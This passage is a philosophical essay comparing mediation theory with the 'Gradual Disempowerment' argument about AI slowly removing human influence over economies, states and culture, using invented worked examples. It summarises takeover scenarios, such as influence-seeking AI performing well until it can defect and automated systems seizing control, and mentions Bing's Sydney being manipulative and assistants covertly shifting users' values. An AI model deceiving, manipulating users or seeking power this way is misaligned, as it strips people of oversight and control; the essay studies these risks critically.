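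The links between systems can also work in people's favour. A government that still answers to its voters can tax AI firms to pay for independent broadcasters, so one system that remains responsive to people may help repair the other two. The argument holds only if the harmful effects outweigh the helpful ones. There are good reasons to think they might, but none shows that this is inevitable, which is why Jedlička's charge of determinism has force.

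### An invented country

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. A country has five million households and a 30% tax on wages, which at first supplies 60% of the state's revenue. Over some decades, AI firms grow enormously and replace most workers. Wage taxes fall to 30% of revenue and then to 5%, and the government gives households much of the new revenue. The "bare minimum" is what the state must spend each year on its forces, officials and debts.

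| | At first | Later | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| State revenue (billions) | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| Share that comes from wages | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Revenue left if all workers strike or refuse to pay (billions) | 40 | 140 | 570 |
| Bare minimum (billions) | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| Average household income after tax | 36,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Part of that income earned as wages | 28,000 | 28,000 | 14,000 |

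At first, a complete tax revolt would leave the government 10 billion short of the minimum it needs, so it has to negotiate. Later, citizens can withhold the same 60 billion, but the government would still have twice what it needs. In the end, a revolt would cost the government a twentieth of its income. By then, the average household has two and a half times as much to spend as it had at first.

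The people in the last column are relatively disempowered. They have lost most of their share of influence, but they live well, and many might honestly say that life has never been better. They would be absolutely disempowered if they could no longer secure even their basic needs. But 76,000 of the household's 90,000 now comes from a government that hardly needs the household. If a later government wants that money for an arms race, the household falls back on 14,000, in a country where AI firms have bid up the price of land and electricity. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the process could plausibly end in extinction, because human flourishing takes up a large amount of the world's resources.

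The government in this example might continue the payments for a century, because its members are decent or afraid of riots. But the citizens now depend on that decency, whereas before they could also rely on being useful. The example leaves out other kinds of leverage. A few hundred technicians who keep the power stations running could have more of it than five million taxpayers, at least until software can do their jobs too.

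### Two earlier accounts of slow failure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a slow loss of control six years earlier. In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), he wrote that the stereotyped picture of catastrophe, a sudden attack by a malicious AI system, was probably wrong. He expected machine learning to make people much better at achieving whatever they can easily measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. In the scenario he called "going out with a whimper", the gap between what is measured and what people want widens. Police forces suppress complaints, and investors own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they are changing the world.

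The essay's other half describes a sudden failure, which it calls a "bang". Training rewards systems that perform well, so a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well until it no longer needs to. During a war or natural disaster, many automated systems might fail or defect at once, leaving people unable to recover.

The "whimper" closely resembles the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI will pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. But Christiano did not intend it as an alternative to a takeover. In Vox, the journalist Dylan Matthews read it as a vision of human irrelevance, and the researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the essay obscured the ending, in which AI systems control the armies. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, and that this half of the essay was misleading in that respect. He had focused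 on the last period when people could still have prevented the disaster. He also explained that he was describing what happens if researchers fail at "intent alignment" (getting AI systems to try to do what their users want), and that he expected researchers to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues defend a view closer to what Vox thought Christiano had said, because their account doesn't depend on a later takeover or a failure of intent alignment.

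Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes AI catastrophes by how they happen. The "decisive" hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or ruins its prospects. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, in which fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, mass surveillance is almost universal, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave society so fragile that a modest shock can make it collapse.

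Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment both develop slowly, but the societies in them go wrong in nearly opposite ways. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, society breaks down, and frequent blackouts would be a warning sign. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an economy and a state that keep working, perhaps better than ever, for purposes that have less and less to do with people. A country could be far into this process and still have record growth and a perfectly reliable grid. Backup systems and spare capacity would help against a collapse, but they would do almost nothing for people whose own institutions no longer need them.

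Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate dangers. Chin selected the sudden kind because it is one of the risks that motivate the capability tests leading AI companies already run. Gradual loss of control is not one of those risks, and it is hard to see how company testing could cover it, since it could happen even if every model involved passed every test.

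### Could people stay useful, or at least rich?

The old economic principle of comparative advantage gives a reason to doubt that people will become useless. Someone who is worse at everything can still find work as long as the better party's time is limited. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour in which she doesn't operate. Similarly, if computing power is limited, AI systems should do what they are best at and leave the rest to people.

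Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, accepts this for the short term. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which he expects AI eventually to become so cheap and broadly effective that the principle no longer helps. If software drafts a contract for 50 cents, no client will pay a person more than that for the same contract, so a lawyer who needs a day to draft one earns 50 cents a day. She still has a comparative advantage, but she can't live on that wage. How reassuring the principle is therefore depends on how scarce computing power remains.

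*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies two shrinking areas of work that might stay human: tasks that need a body and tasks whose results nobody can measure. People may also keep jobs checking AI output, because a firm that relies on unchecked output may be liable for the consequences. The paper calls all of this work precarious, since better measurement and simulation would open these areas to AI as well. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likewise suggests that physical work may take longer to automate than cognitive work, so plumbers would have more time than lawyers before AI could replace them.

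*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this retreat with people who have two skills and a fixed amount of time to practise them. If they hand one skill to AI and do nothing with the time they save, that skill collapses and the other stays stable. If they spend all the saved time on the other skill, their overall ability rises modestly. Once AI can do both, both skills collapse however people use their time. The model covers skills, not wages, and real people might keep practising skills that software performs better, as chess players do. Still, if the model is roughly right, a few good years for retrained workers would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

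People who can't sell their work could still live off what they own, as many retired people do. A commenter on the forum post announcing Kulveit and colleagues' paper thinks it much more likely that somebody, whether shareholders, taxpayers or corrupt politicians, gets massively rich and can choose what to consume. This is a serious objection, because human owners would still be customers.

Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, replies with the history of the feudal aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, the aristocrats held great wealth and controlled the political system, but they still lost relative power. One reason Millidge gives is that the form of capital changed, with machines, railways and canals gaining importance over land. Humanity could become a similar class, living on the rents of an economy it does not run. However, the aristocrats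 lost their position to other people, and many of them stayed rich, so their history is a good example of relative but not absolute disempowerment.

Most people own little capital, so they would depend on redistribution. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed taxing capital instead of labour and using the money to give citizens wealth and ownership. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper proposing that AI agents act through companies with human owners, points out that someone must receive the returns from automation and that governments could direct them to people who lose their jobs. It recommends political remedies for other kinds of disempowerment, arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

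Redistribution would be a good defence against absolute disempowerment for as long as it lasted. It would do less to prevent relative disempowerment, which the citizens of the invented country experienced despite receiving generous payments throughout. The legal right to vote may well survive too, but the objection also depends on officials continuing to obey voters after they no longer need the voters' work, and whether they would is the question the argument started from. A later government would find it harder to take back shares in AI companies than to stop a monthly payment, so Altman's proposal is stronger on this point than a basic income.

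*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the danger at about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That figure is a guess, and the categories overlap, since a world in which AI's owners keep their influence and everyone else loses it would also count as a concentration of power. The essay also raises the objection that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. This is the best practical objection to the argument, because slow change does leave time to react. But people would have to react while they still had leverage, and in the invented country they lost it while their incomes were rising and they had little reason to complain.

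## When AI stands between people and the world, and when it takes their place

Mediation theorists have mostly written about technologies that stand between people and the world, such as a navigation app that guides a driver through a city. Gradual disempowerment depends on cases where AI takes a person's place, such as a van that drives itself. If the two theories describe one process, mediation theory should also apply to the van, which has no driver.

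### Two senses of "mediated"

Kulveit and colleagues say that earlier technologies, such as the printing press, video cameras and web analytics, "mediated human cultural participation". They grant that these tools had enormous effects, but argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human cognition in all its roles in cultural evolution.

*Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that mediation describes the past but denies that it will describe the future. Its discussion of the economy gives the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic but needs a person who knows which sum is worth doing. AI systems increasingly do the arithmetic and also work out which sums are worth doing.

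*Gradual Disempowerment* accepts a weaker claim than Verbeek makes. In its passage on the printing press, only people participate, and the press spreads what they produce. Verbeek would add that the press helped create a new kind of reader, so part of the agreement about the past is only in wording.

Kulveit and colleagues are much closer to him when they describe the present. They call AI "an unusually active shaper" of how people create and communicate, since it suggests phrasings and influences taste even when it only assists. They also expect mediation to continue. They suggest that people may come to need AI to reach parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Someone may soon read a novel that one model wrote, another edited and a third recommended. AI would then have replaced the author and the editor, but it would still mediate for the reader. So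 we have to ask about replacement separately for each role.

Kulveit and colleagues' own example of culture spread by machines is also a mixed case. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive and occasionally manipulative. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney as an early cultural strain that spreads because machines reproduce it easily, but it also spread because people found it fascinating.

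### A sale with no person in it

Suppose a data centre's purchasing program detects that some pumps are wearing out. It requests quotes from three manufacturers' sales programs, negotiates, and orders forty pumps. No person reads the offers. Each of Ihde's formulas contains a human, a technology and a world, but it isn't obvious who the human is here.

Machines have long dealt with other machines. A thermostat switches on a boiler, and mediation theorists call this a background relation because somebody lives in the warm house. They can say the same of the pumps, since people near the data centre hear its hum and may pay more for electricity. That is fair, but the formula leaves out a difference between the two cases. The person in the house set the thermostat and can turn it up if she is cold. The data centre's neighbour has no such control, and the sale would go ahead on the same terms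 if she moved away.

Another reply is that technologies can have a directedness, or intentionality, of their own, so a relation needn't start from a human aim. This is why Wellner reverses the arrow in her formulas. In one of her examples, investment banks use software that infers brokers' moods from their typing speed to restrain them when markets move sharply. She describes the brokers as "subordinated" to the analysis.

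Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024), in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, go further and argue that ChatGPT itself interprets. A person reading a thermometer does the interpreting, but ChatGPT has to interpret the request and its training data before the user has anything to read. They don't claim that it understands text as people do, and they present the argument as speculative. Their formula is I → ChatGPT → (Data-)World, which still begins with a person. In a footnote, they set aside back-end uses and prompts written by bots, where there need not be a person at the beginning.

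A newer revision has the same limit. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (Rost, 2026) replaces the pair of human and computer with a human, a language model and a computer that the model rebuilds as the person works. For example, when a user types "To Stephanie" on a blank screen, the model builds an email form around the words. Rost allows the model some initiative, but the interaction still begins when a user expresses an intention.

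A formula without an "I", such as algorithm → algorithm → dataset, would be easy to write, but it is unclear what a phenomenologist would then study. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) want researchers to ask of encounters with AI, "How did it feel?", which nobody could answer about the pumps. Verbeek and Rosenberger insist on distinguishing humans from technologies as a matter of method, so that analysis can start from a subject's point of view. Without the person, mediation theory could perhaps still describe the sale, but it would move towards Latour's approach, which treats people and things symmetrically.

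### People at the end of the chain

A transaction may affect people even if no person takes part in it. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* credits the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom with the term "double mediation", for cases in which a person perceives a world that a machine has already interpreted. He was writing about face recognition. A screen shows a match between a visitor and a name on a list, and a guard then interprets the match.

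Mediation theory also extends to longer chains. A manager may read one model's summary of reports that other models wrote, and the theory applies as long as she reads the summary. But she has less and less to check it against. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren remark that ChatGPT to some extent "unburdens the human" of the work of interpreting. That is already replacement on a small scale, because a person used to do that work, even though the AI is still mediating.

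The best reply is that AI can shape people without their reading anything. When a bank's model refuses a woman a loan, she becomes a bad risk, and this may change which flats she looks at and what she thinks she can expect from life. *Institutions and other things* starts from the claim, by Ihde and the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris, that people are made by the things they make. It adds that people also make economic, institutional and political arrangements, which AI increasingly supports. If these arrangements make people too, then credit, tax and hiring systems can constitute debtors, citizens and applicants who have never seen the models involved.

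This reply answers the charge that mediation theory doesn't apply to automated institutions, but it doesn't show that the people in question have any influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an extreme future to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Technology constitutes a dairy cow about as thoroughly as it can constitute any animal, through her breeding, feed and milking schedule. A mediation theorist could describe in detail how the milking machine shapes her, but she would still have no influence over how the farm is run.

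Mediation theorists ask how technology shapes a person. To find out whether AI has replaced her, we have to ask separately whether the outcome would have changed if she had decided differently.

### Is there anything purely human to replace?

Marco Pavanini's *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* questions the assumption, which seems to underlie talk of replacement, that humans were originally separate from technology. He argues that we never were, and that machines which reproduce our abilities can make us feel diminished only if we think we were. The oldest securely dated stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, while the genus *Homo* appeared about 2.8 million years ago. Our ancestors evolved in surroundings that tools had already altered, which favoured bodies and minds that were good with tools.

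Pavanini thinks postphenomenologists ought to agree but often don't. Verbeek writes that intentionality used to belong to "the realm of the exclusively human" until technologies such as neural implants and antidepressants began to merge with people. That implies technology had once left something untouched. Pavanini asks how an antidepressant differs in this respect from a traditional medicinal infusion, or an implant from a denture. Ihde imagined people living without technology in a sheltered garden, where they ate fish and nuts. Pavanini asks how they caught the fish and cracked the nuts without tools.

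Verbeek could easily answer part of this criticism by saying that implants alter people more deeply than infusions do, without claiming that implants are the first things to alter people. But a mediation theorist can't both calm fears of replacement by saying that humans and technology were never separate and claim that the latest device merged them.

The criticism weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument much less. Their argument requires only that AI could take over a function that people perform, though their talk of replacing "human cognition" may make cognition sound like a pure substance. A medieval scribe's skill depended on pens, ink and an alphabet, but the printing press could still take over his work. Pavanini himself says he doesn't wish to play down the risk of mass unemployment.

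The danger may be even greater if Pavanini is right. If people acquire their abilities through practice with tools, they can lose those abilities when the practice stops, whereas someone who believes in a purely human core can hope that it will survive while software does the work. Pavanini draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that technology can both give us our faculties and deprive us of them.

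### One job, filled four ways

In this invented example, a furniture company needs someone to plan its deliveries. One applicant did similar work until five years ago, when she left to care for her father.

At first, a recruiter reads 200 applications alone, spending three minutes on each, or ten hours in total. Technology already affects what she sees, because a CV lists dated jobs and five years of unpaid nursing appear as a gap. A mediation theorist would notice that the CV's format helps make those years look like a fault. The disempowerment account is less relevant here, except that the company depends on the recruiter's judgement. She can ring the applicant to ask about the gap, or she can reject her out of prejudice. Either way, the recruiter can change the outcome, and the applicant can change it by persuading her.

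Now the company buys software that ranks applications by predicted fit. The applicant comes 140th, and the recruiter reads the top thirty in an hour and a half. This is double mediation, in which the recruiter sees a list of applications that the software has already interpreted. She also faces a new decision, because choosing number 140 now means departing from the ranking and perhaps having to explain why.

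The recruiter may defer to the list even when nobody makes her. Yun and colleagues had people chat with an AI companion for a month and then showed them its estimate of their values. Five of twenty participants preferred that estimate to the one from their own questionnaire answers. Others found the AI's reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves, and several noticed this bias as it happened. If people defer to software about their own values, a recruiter may well defer to it about a stranger. The sample is small, though, and deference isn't always a mistake. One participant realised that she had misread survey questions that the AI had interpreted correctly.

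Kulveit and colleagues would focus on the time the ranking saves. Once it saves the recruiter a day, competition pushes her manager to give her six vacancies at a time, and she can no longer read everything even if she wants to. She may be paid more for this. In a simplified model they include, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

The two accounts complement each other here. Mediation theory explains why the recruiter no longer wants to look further down the list, and the disempowerment account explains why she is also under pressure not to. But she can still scroll down to number 140 and, if she likes what she finds, give that applicant an interview.

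Next, applicants start using AI to write their letters. Applying now takes almost no effort, and 4,000 applications arrive. Reading them would take the recruiter five working weeks, so the company lets its software reject all but five and moves her to other work. A manager interviews those five.

There is plenty of mediation on the applicant's side. She asks a chatbot to describe her, it turns the years with her father into "experience in care coordination", and she has to decide whether that is true of her. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* examines similar encounters. One man had to tell ChatGPT that he was a writer and not a photographer, and another said that its description "sounded like me without being about me". The chapter uses these cases to argue against the claim that algorithms replace people's self-reflection. It argues that users judge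 and correct the model's output and often share it with others, so their agency is "distributed, not eclipsed".

That describes the applicant well while she edits her letter. But once she sends it, the screening model produces a profile of her that she never sees, and the rejection contains nothing she could correct. The people in the chapter's main case could read the description of them and respond to it.

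In the chapter, political understanding doesn't require seeing inside the system. It mentions gig workers who learned to game Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm, and applicants could learn in the same way which letters get through. Their letters would then come to suit a machine reader. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to exert this kind of pressure on culture in general. Wellner adds that other AI systems now produce a growing share of the data that algorithms work on. If the company retrains its screener on recent applications, some of the training data will be letters that other models wrote to get past it. The standard for a good applicant could then change a lot without anyone at the company deciding to change it.

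AI has now replaced the recruiter in reading letters. The manager can still change the criteria or pull a letter out of the pile, and a regulator could restrict the software. The applicant can adjust her letter, but she has nobody to ask for an exception. The company still wants a human planner, so somebody will get the job.

In the last version, AI runs the company's strategy as well as its hiring. It decides what to make, where to sell it and whether to employ anyone. When it compares a human planner with a software agent, it buys the agent and never advertises the job, partly because the law makes the planner expensive. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems face few equivalent costs.

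In this case the company doesn't want applications, so the woman never becomes an applicant and is never rejected. The reply that automated systems still constitute people as applicants therefore fails here. A mediation theorist can describe what she becomes instead, perhaps a claimant at a benefits office that also runs on software, and how this affects what she thinks her experience is worth. Kulveit and colleagues don't describe any single life as closely. But the mediation theorist's analysis starts from the consequences for her and explains little about how the company reached its decision.

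In principle, shareholders and directors could still change the outcome by overruling the system or buying another one. But the system's decisions may be too fast and complex for people to oversee, and competitors wouldn't be trying to oversee theirs. Buying another system would achieve little if all the available ones recommended the same thing. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A government could tax the software agent or require a human planner. The woman could change the outcome only by joining other people to press for such a law.

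### Shaping in one direction

Co-shaping is supposed to run both ways. In the furniture company, technology affects people at least as much at the end as at the beginning, but the people in and around the company have less and less effect on what it does. A mediation theorist could therefore describe gradual disempowerment as co-shaping that becomes nearly one-sided. Neither Verbeek nor Kulveit puts it this way, but it fits what each says. Their descriptions largely agree while a person stands between the software's output and the outcome. Once that person is gone, mediation theorists can still trace how the system affects people, but the disempowerment account better explains why people have so little influence over it.

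A mediation theorist might object that AI never really takes people's place, because it learns from what they have written. The system that runs the company, for example, presumably learned strategy from human managers. But this influence comes from the past and doesn't let people respond to later events, just as a man whose will shapes his family for decades can't amend it when his children fall out over the house.

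The two accounts also lead to different advice while the recruiter still has her job. Verbeek's idea of accompaniment suggests improving the ranking from within, and *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* recommends that designers build in "productive friction" so that people can question and revise what AI gives them. The software might make the recruiter read ten low-ranked applications before it shows her the list. This would probably help the woman at number 140, but it would add half an hour of work per vacancy, which a competitor could save by leaving the friction out. If the designers instead make the ranking so fair and accurate that the recruiter almost never needs to correct it, the company has less reason to keep paying her to check it.

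## Judging a loss when AI also shapes what people want

Suppose that after two years the recruiter at the furniture company has come to prefer the ranked list. She finds unranked applications exhausting and would refuse if her manager offered to switch the software off. She has less influence over who gets the job than she used to, but she has the arrangement she wants. This is awkward for Kulveit and colleagues, who judge a societal system's alignment by what people want. If AI helps shape those wants, people's satisfaction is poor evidence that they still influence the system.

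### The problem in six steps

The problem follows from putting Kulveit and colleagues' definition next to the central claim of mediation theory.

1. A societal system is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want.
2. AI helps to form what people want.
3. The match between a system and people's wants can therefore improve in two ways: the system can change what it provides, or people can come to want what it already provides.
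4. People don't need any influence over the system for their wants to change like this.
5. So a system could satisfy people completely even though nothing they did could alter it.
6. By the definition in step 1, that system is perfectly aligned, although the people in it have lost all influence.

Some notation makes this easier to see. Let $x_t$ be what a system provides at time $t$, $p_t$ what people want from it, and $s$ a measure of how well the two match. Alignment is then

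$$A_t = s(x_t, p_t).$$

$A_t$ rises when a bus company adds a route its passengers have asked for, which moves $x_t$ towards $p_t$. It rises just as much if the passengers instead give up on the route and learn to like staying at home, which moves $p_t$ towards $x_t$. Influence is roughly how much $x_t$ would change if $p_t$ did, and it can be zero even when $A_t$ is at its maximum.

Kulveit and colleagues can consistently accept step 6 because they define disempowerment by what people can influence. But they argue that people lose control as systems drift away from what people want. In step 6, people lose control without that drift, so anyone watching for dissatisfaction would see nothing wrong.

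Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before AI. In 1983 Jon Elster used the fable of the fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, to illustrate what he called adaptive preferences. No one else profits when the fox changes his mind, but a company that sells AI companions earns more when its users want more of them, so it has a reason to encourage such a change.

Like mediation theorists, Nora Ammann, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, holds step 2. She argued in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. In her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she asks designers to avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and blocking legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out an AI system that keeps everyone's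 values exactly as they are.

Step 5 is only the claim that a system "could" satisfy powerless people completely, and some wants are harder to change than others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into layers, from passing urges through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values such as security and benevolence, and reports that the abstract values are relatively persistent. It also cites evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. People are therefore unlikely to stop minding hunger or fear. They seem much more likely to adapt to AI administration, since hardly anyone has a firm view on who should assess housing benefit claims unless their own claim has gone wrong.

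### How values change along with technology

Mediation theorists also claim that technology changes the moral standards by which people judge it. Philosophers call this joint development of technology and morality "technomoral change". In *Beyond checklists*, Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek (2015) approach it through what they call soft impacts, which are changes in people's identities, relationships or norms. Hard impacts, such as pollution or unemployment, are those an assessor can put a number on.

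The main example is telecare, in which nurses and doctors look after patients at a distance. Some physicians had no objection to what the equipment did medically, but refused to use it because it moved part of their responsibility to a telecare centre, and they did not want to become that kind of doctor. Telecare also made discrimination less likely, because nurses who could not see their patients could not judge them hastily by their appearance. An assessor with a fixed list of possible harms would have missed this.

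Other changes take decades. Kiran and colleagues cite the argument that the contraceptive pill, by separating sex from procreation, contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. The size of that contribution is hard to know because so much else changed in the same period, including the law. But the example shows that a technology's moral effects can reach far beyond its purpose, and that it would have been odd to assess the pill in 1960 only by the sexual morality of the time.

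They conclude that people judge a technology partly by standards it has helped to form. When care changes, people's ideas of good care change too. Someone who has only known face-to-face appointments may find video care cold, while a patient who has relied on it for ten years may not. This is why they, too, want ethicists to accompany a technology from within.

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, looked for such a change while it was happening. They began with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to steer early on, but by the time people know what it will do, it is hard to steer. Technomoral change makes the dilemma worse, because early on people also don't know how the technology will alter the values by which they will judge it. Some ethicists respond by writing scenarios of future morality, which Kudina and Verbeek consider too speculative to be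 reliable. Others treat the introduction of a technology as a social experiment to regulate along the way, which Kudina and Verbeek think gives up on anticipation.

Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions of Google Glass, which had a camera as well as a display, to see how people talked about privacy. They report that people articulated new meanings of privacy in response to the device, and call this "morality in the making". In an invented example, a woman in a café expects strangers to see her and doesn't mind. Once one of them might be recording, she may want to be seen without anyone keeping the picture, a wish she never needed to name before. Kudina and Verbeek think that studying such discussions allows a modest kind of anticipation, based on what people already say.

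The study is reasonable evidence that a technology can prompt people to rethink a value, but weaker evidence for the sort of change that step 5 needs. People who discuss a gadget online don't represent the whole public, and finding new words for privacy is a much smaller change than wanting a different sort of life. Google also stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015, so few people had the chance to get used to it. The case is somewhat reassuring, though, because many people objected to Glass on grounds of privacy. A value can still give people reasons to reject a technology while that technology is changing it.

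Dorrestijn (2015) doubts that mediation theory leaves enough room for such objections. In *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves*, he agrees that technology shapes people's moral outlook, but complains that Verbeek treats this as the answer in ethics when it is the problem ethics should address. If mediated morality is all the morality there is, he argues, then being good amounts to subjection to the rule of technology, though he adds that Verbeek probably doesn't intend this. The charge looks too harsh given *Beyond checklists*, which Verbeek co-wrote. There, Kiran and colleagues say that patients need not be content to become a kind of patient they don't want to be, and they regard refusing a technology as a considered act, not a failure to keep up. But they don't explain how to decide which outcomes are better once the technology has changed people's idea of "better", beyond allowing existing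 ethical theories to inform the decision.

### The footnote on culture and welfare

Kulveit and colleagues face the same difficulty in their discussion of culture. In their fourth footnote, they grant that culture forms much of what people want. They note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures through most of history. They answer that we can still analyse how different cultural patterns affect human welfare, even if culture determines most preferences.

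When a practice injures or kills people, we can judge it harmful without settling whose values are right. In imperial China, many mothers bound their daughters' feet and sincerely thought it was good for them, but the practice broke bones and left women unable to walk far. If AI spread an ideology that led people to starve themselves, an observer could call it harmful however fervently its followers believed in it.

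It works less well for relative disempowerment, because the people concerned live comfortably. The answer depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, or freedom from suffering, comfortable people have lost nothing. If it is getting what one wants, the argument is back at step 1. Kulveit and colleagues could adopt a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, and include control over their own future. They could then conclude that comfortable people have still lost something, but a critic could ask whether control is on the list only because Kulveit and colleagues live in a culture that prizes it. The critic's best example is in the paper's own footnote.

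They can partly reply that many societies with little interest in individual freedom have fought hard against foreign rule, so the wish for collective control is much more widespread than modern individualism. But this only describes what people have wanted so far, and people could stop wanting collective control.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. These peoples' artists have better tools and reach more people than before, yet their cultures are relatively marginal within modern states. The comparison shows how a culture can flourish and lose influence at once. But it is persuasive largely because many of these peoples remember governing themselves and want to do so again. It is less informative about a population that has stopped caring about self-government.

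### A contented country

The following example of such a population uses invented numbers. When AI companions first appear in a country, 80% of adults would rather confide in a person, and 75% want human officials to decide on benefits, planning and budgets. The companions are patient and available at night. Software clears the backlog at the benefits office, then takes over planning, and eventually drafts the national budget, which ministers sign. Thirty years later, 85% of adults would rather confide in a companion, and 90% prefer AI administration. Fewer people are lonely, a benefit claim takes minutes, and nobody was forced to accept these changes.

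Whether these people have lost something depends on the standard.

| Standard | Question | Answer for this country |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences held before AI | Would people have wanted this before AI arrived? | Mostly not, so it is a loss |
| Welfare | Are their lives going well? | Apparently, so it isn't a loss |
| Values endorsed on reflection | Would they still approve after thinking it over properly? | It depends on how they came to approve |
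| Power to contest and revise | Could they change the arrangement if they came to want something else? | The description doesn't say |

### Going by earlier preferences, or by welfare

Using earlier preferences is attractive because the companions had no part in forming them, but other technologies did. The adults in the first survey had grown up with television and telephones, so a mediation theorist can accept their answers as a record of what people wanted in a particular year, but not as preferences free of technology's influence.

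The answers may not even record people's preferences very well. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people form their preferences while answering. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. Someone who says in advance that she wouldn't want an AI companion is also guessing about something she has never tried.

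Kulveit and colleagues would have to accept unwelcome conclusions if they adopted this standard. If we can use the preferences people had before AI to judge what came after it, we can do the same with the preferences people had before the pill. The growing acceptance of same-sex relationships would then count as a loss wherever the previous generation disapproved. The standard would also become unusable within a century, when nobody in the country will have had any preferences before AI. It could still serve as a warning. When a large majority reverses its view of a product, it is worth finding out who profited and what they did to cause the reversal.

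Welfare looks more promising to a mediation theorist. She doesn't have to believe in an untouched human nature to think that pain, hunger and early death are bad, because they are also bad for people shaped by technology. She would be more careful with subtler measures. If AI companions have changed what people mean by friendship, a survey that asks whether they have enough close friends no longer measures what it did thirty years earlier. The fall in loneliness might reflect better company or a lower standard for it, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

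As described, the contented country passes. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. They picture AI companions as coworkers, advisers, therapists and romantic partners, and say that this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry that people would be far less able to steer their culture, so harmful ideas and addictive content, to which people are already susceptible, would spread more easily.

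This worry is about consequences, so it makes influence valuable as a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues could rest their whole case on such consequences, and it would still be serious, since people whom nobody needs are in a poor position to defend their standard of living. But that would mean giving up the claim that relative disempowerment is an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls. The remaining case would be a forecast, and a long run of good years would be evidence against it.

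### Going by what people endorse on reflection

People sometimes want things they would reject if they thought about them. A gambler may want another hour at the machine and also wish he didn't. Approval after reflection therefore seems to be better evidence than approval alone.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define a related idea in a way that lets them look for it in conversations with an AI assistant. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions don't fit those values, by which they mean deep guiding principles, not momentary preferences.

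In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might falsely tell her that the forest is scrubland. It might press her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs outweigh the environment. Or it might submit something she doesn't believe when she asks it to write her public comment. The definition applies whichever view the assistant promotes, so an assistant that pressed a developer into environmentalism would disempower him too.

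This gives us a way to question the 90% who prefer AI administration. Their approval counts for less if they think AI makes fewer mistakes than it does, or if their AI companions have steadily talked them out of caring whether anyone hears their side. Satisfaction at the time is a poor guide, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

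A mediation theorist can accept most of this but will have trouble with the word "authentic". Sharma and colleagues say that each person must discover her values for herself, which suggests that the values already exist. Verbeek and his co-authors would more naturally say that she has to shape them. They hold that people have a moral obligation to take an active part in how technology shapes them. Ammann narrows the gap by asking how a change came about, and in particular whether the person directed it and could have stopped or reversed it. On this account, someone who decides to learn to love jazz, and listens to it every evening until she does, has changed her values legitimately, whether or not the change fits some original self.

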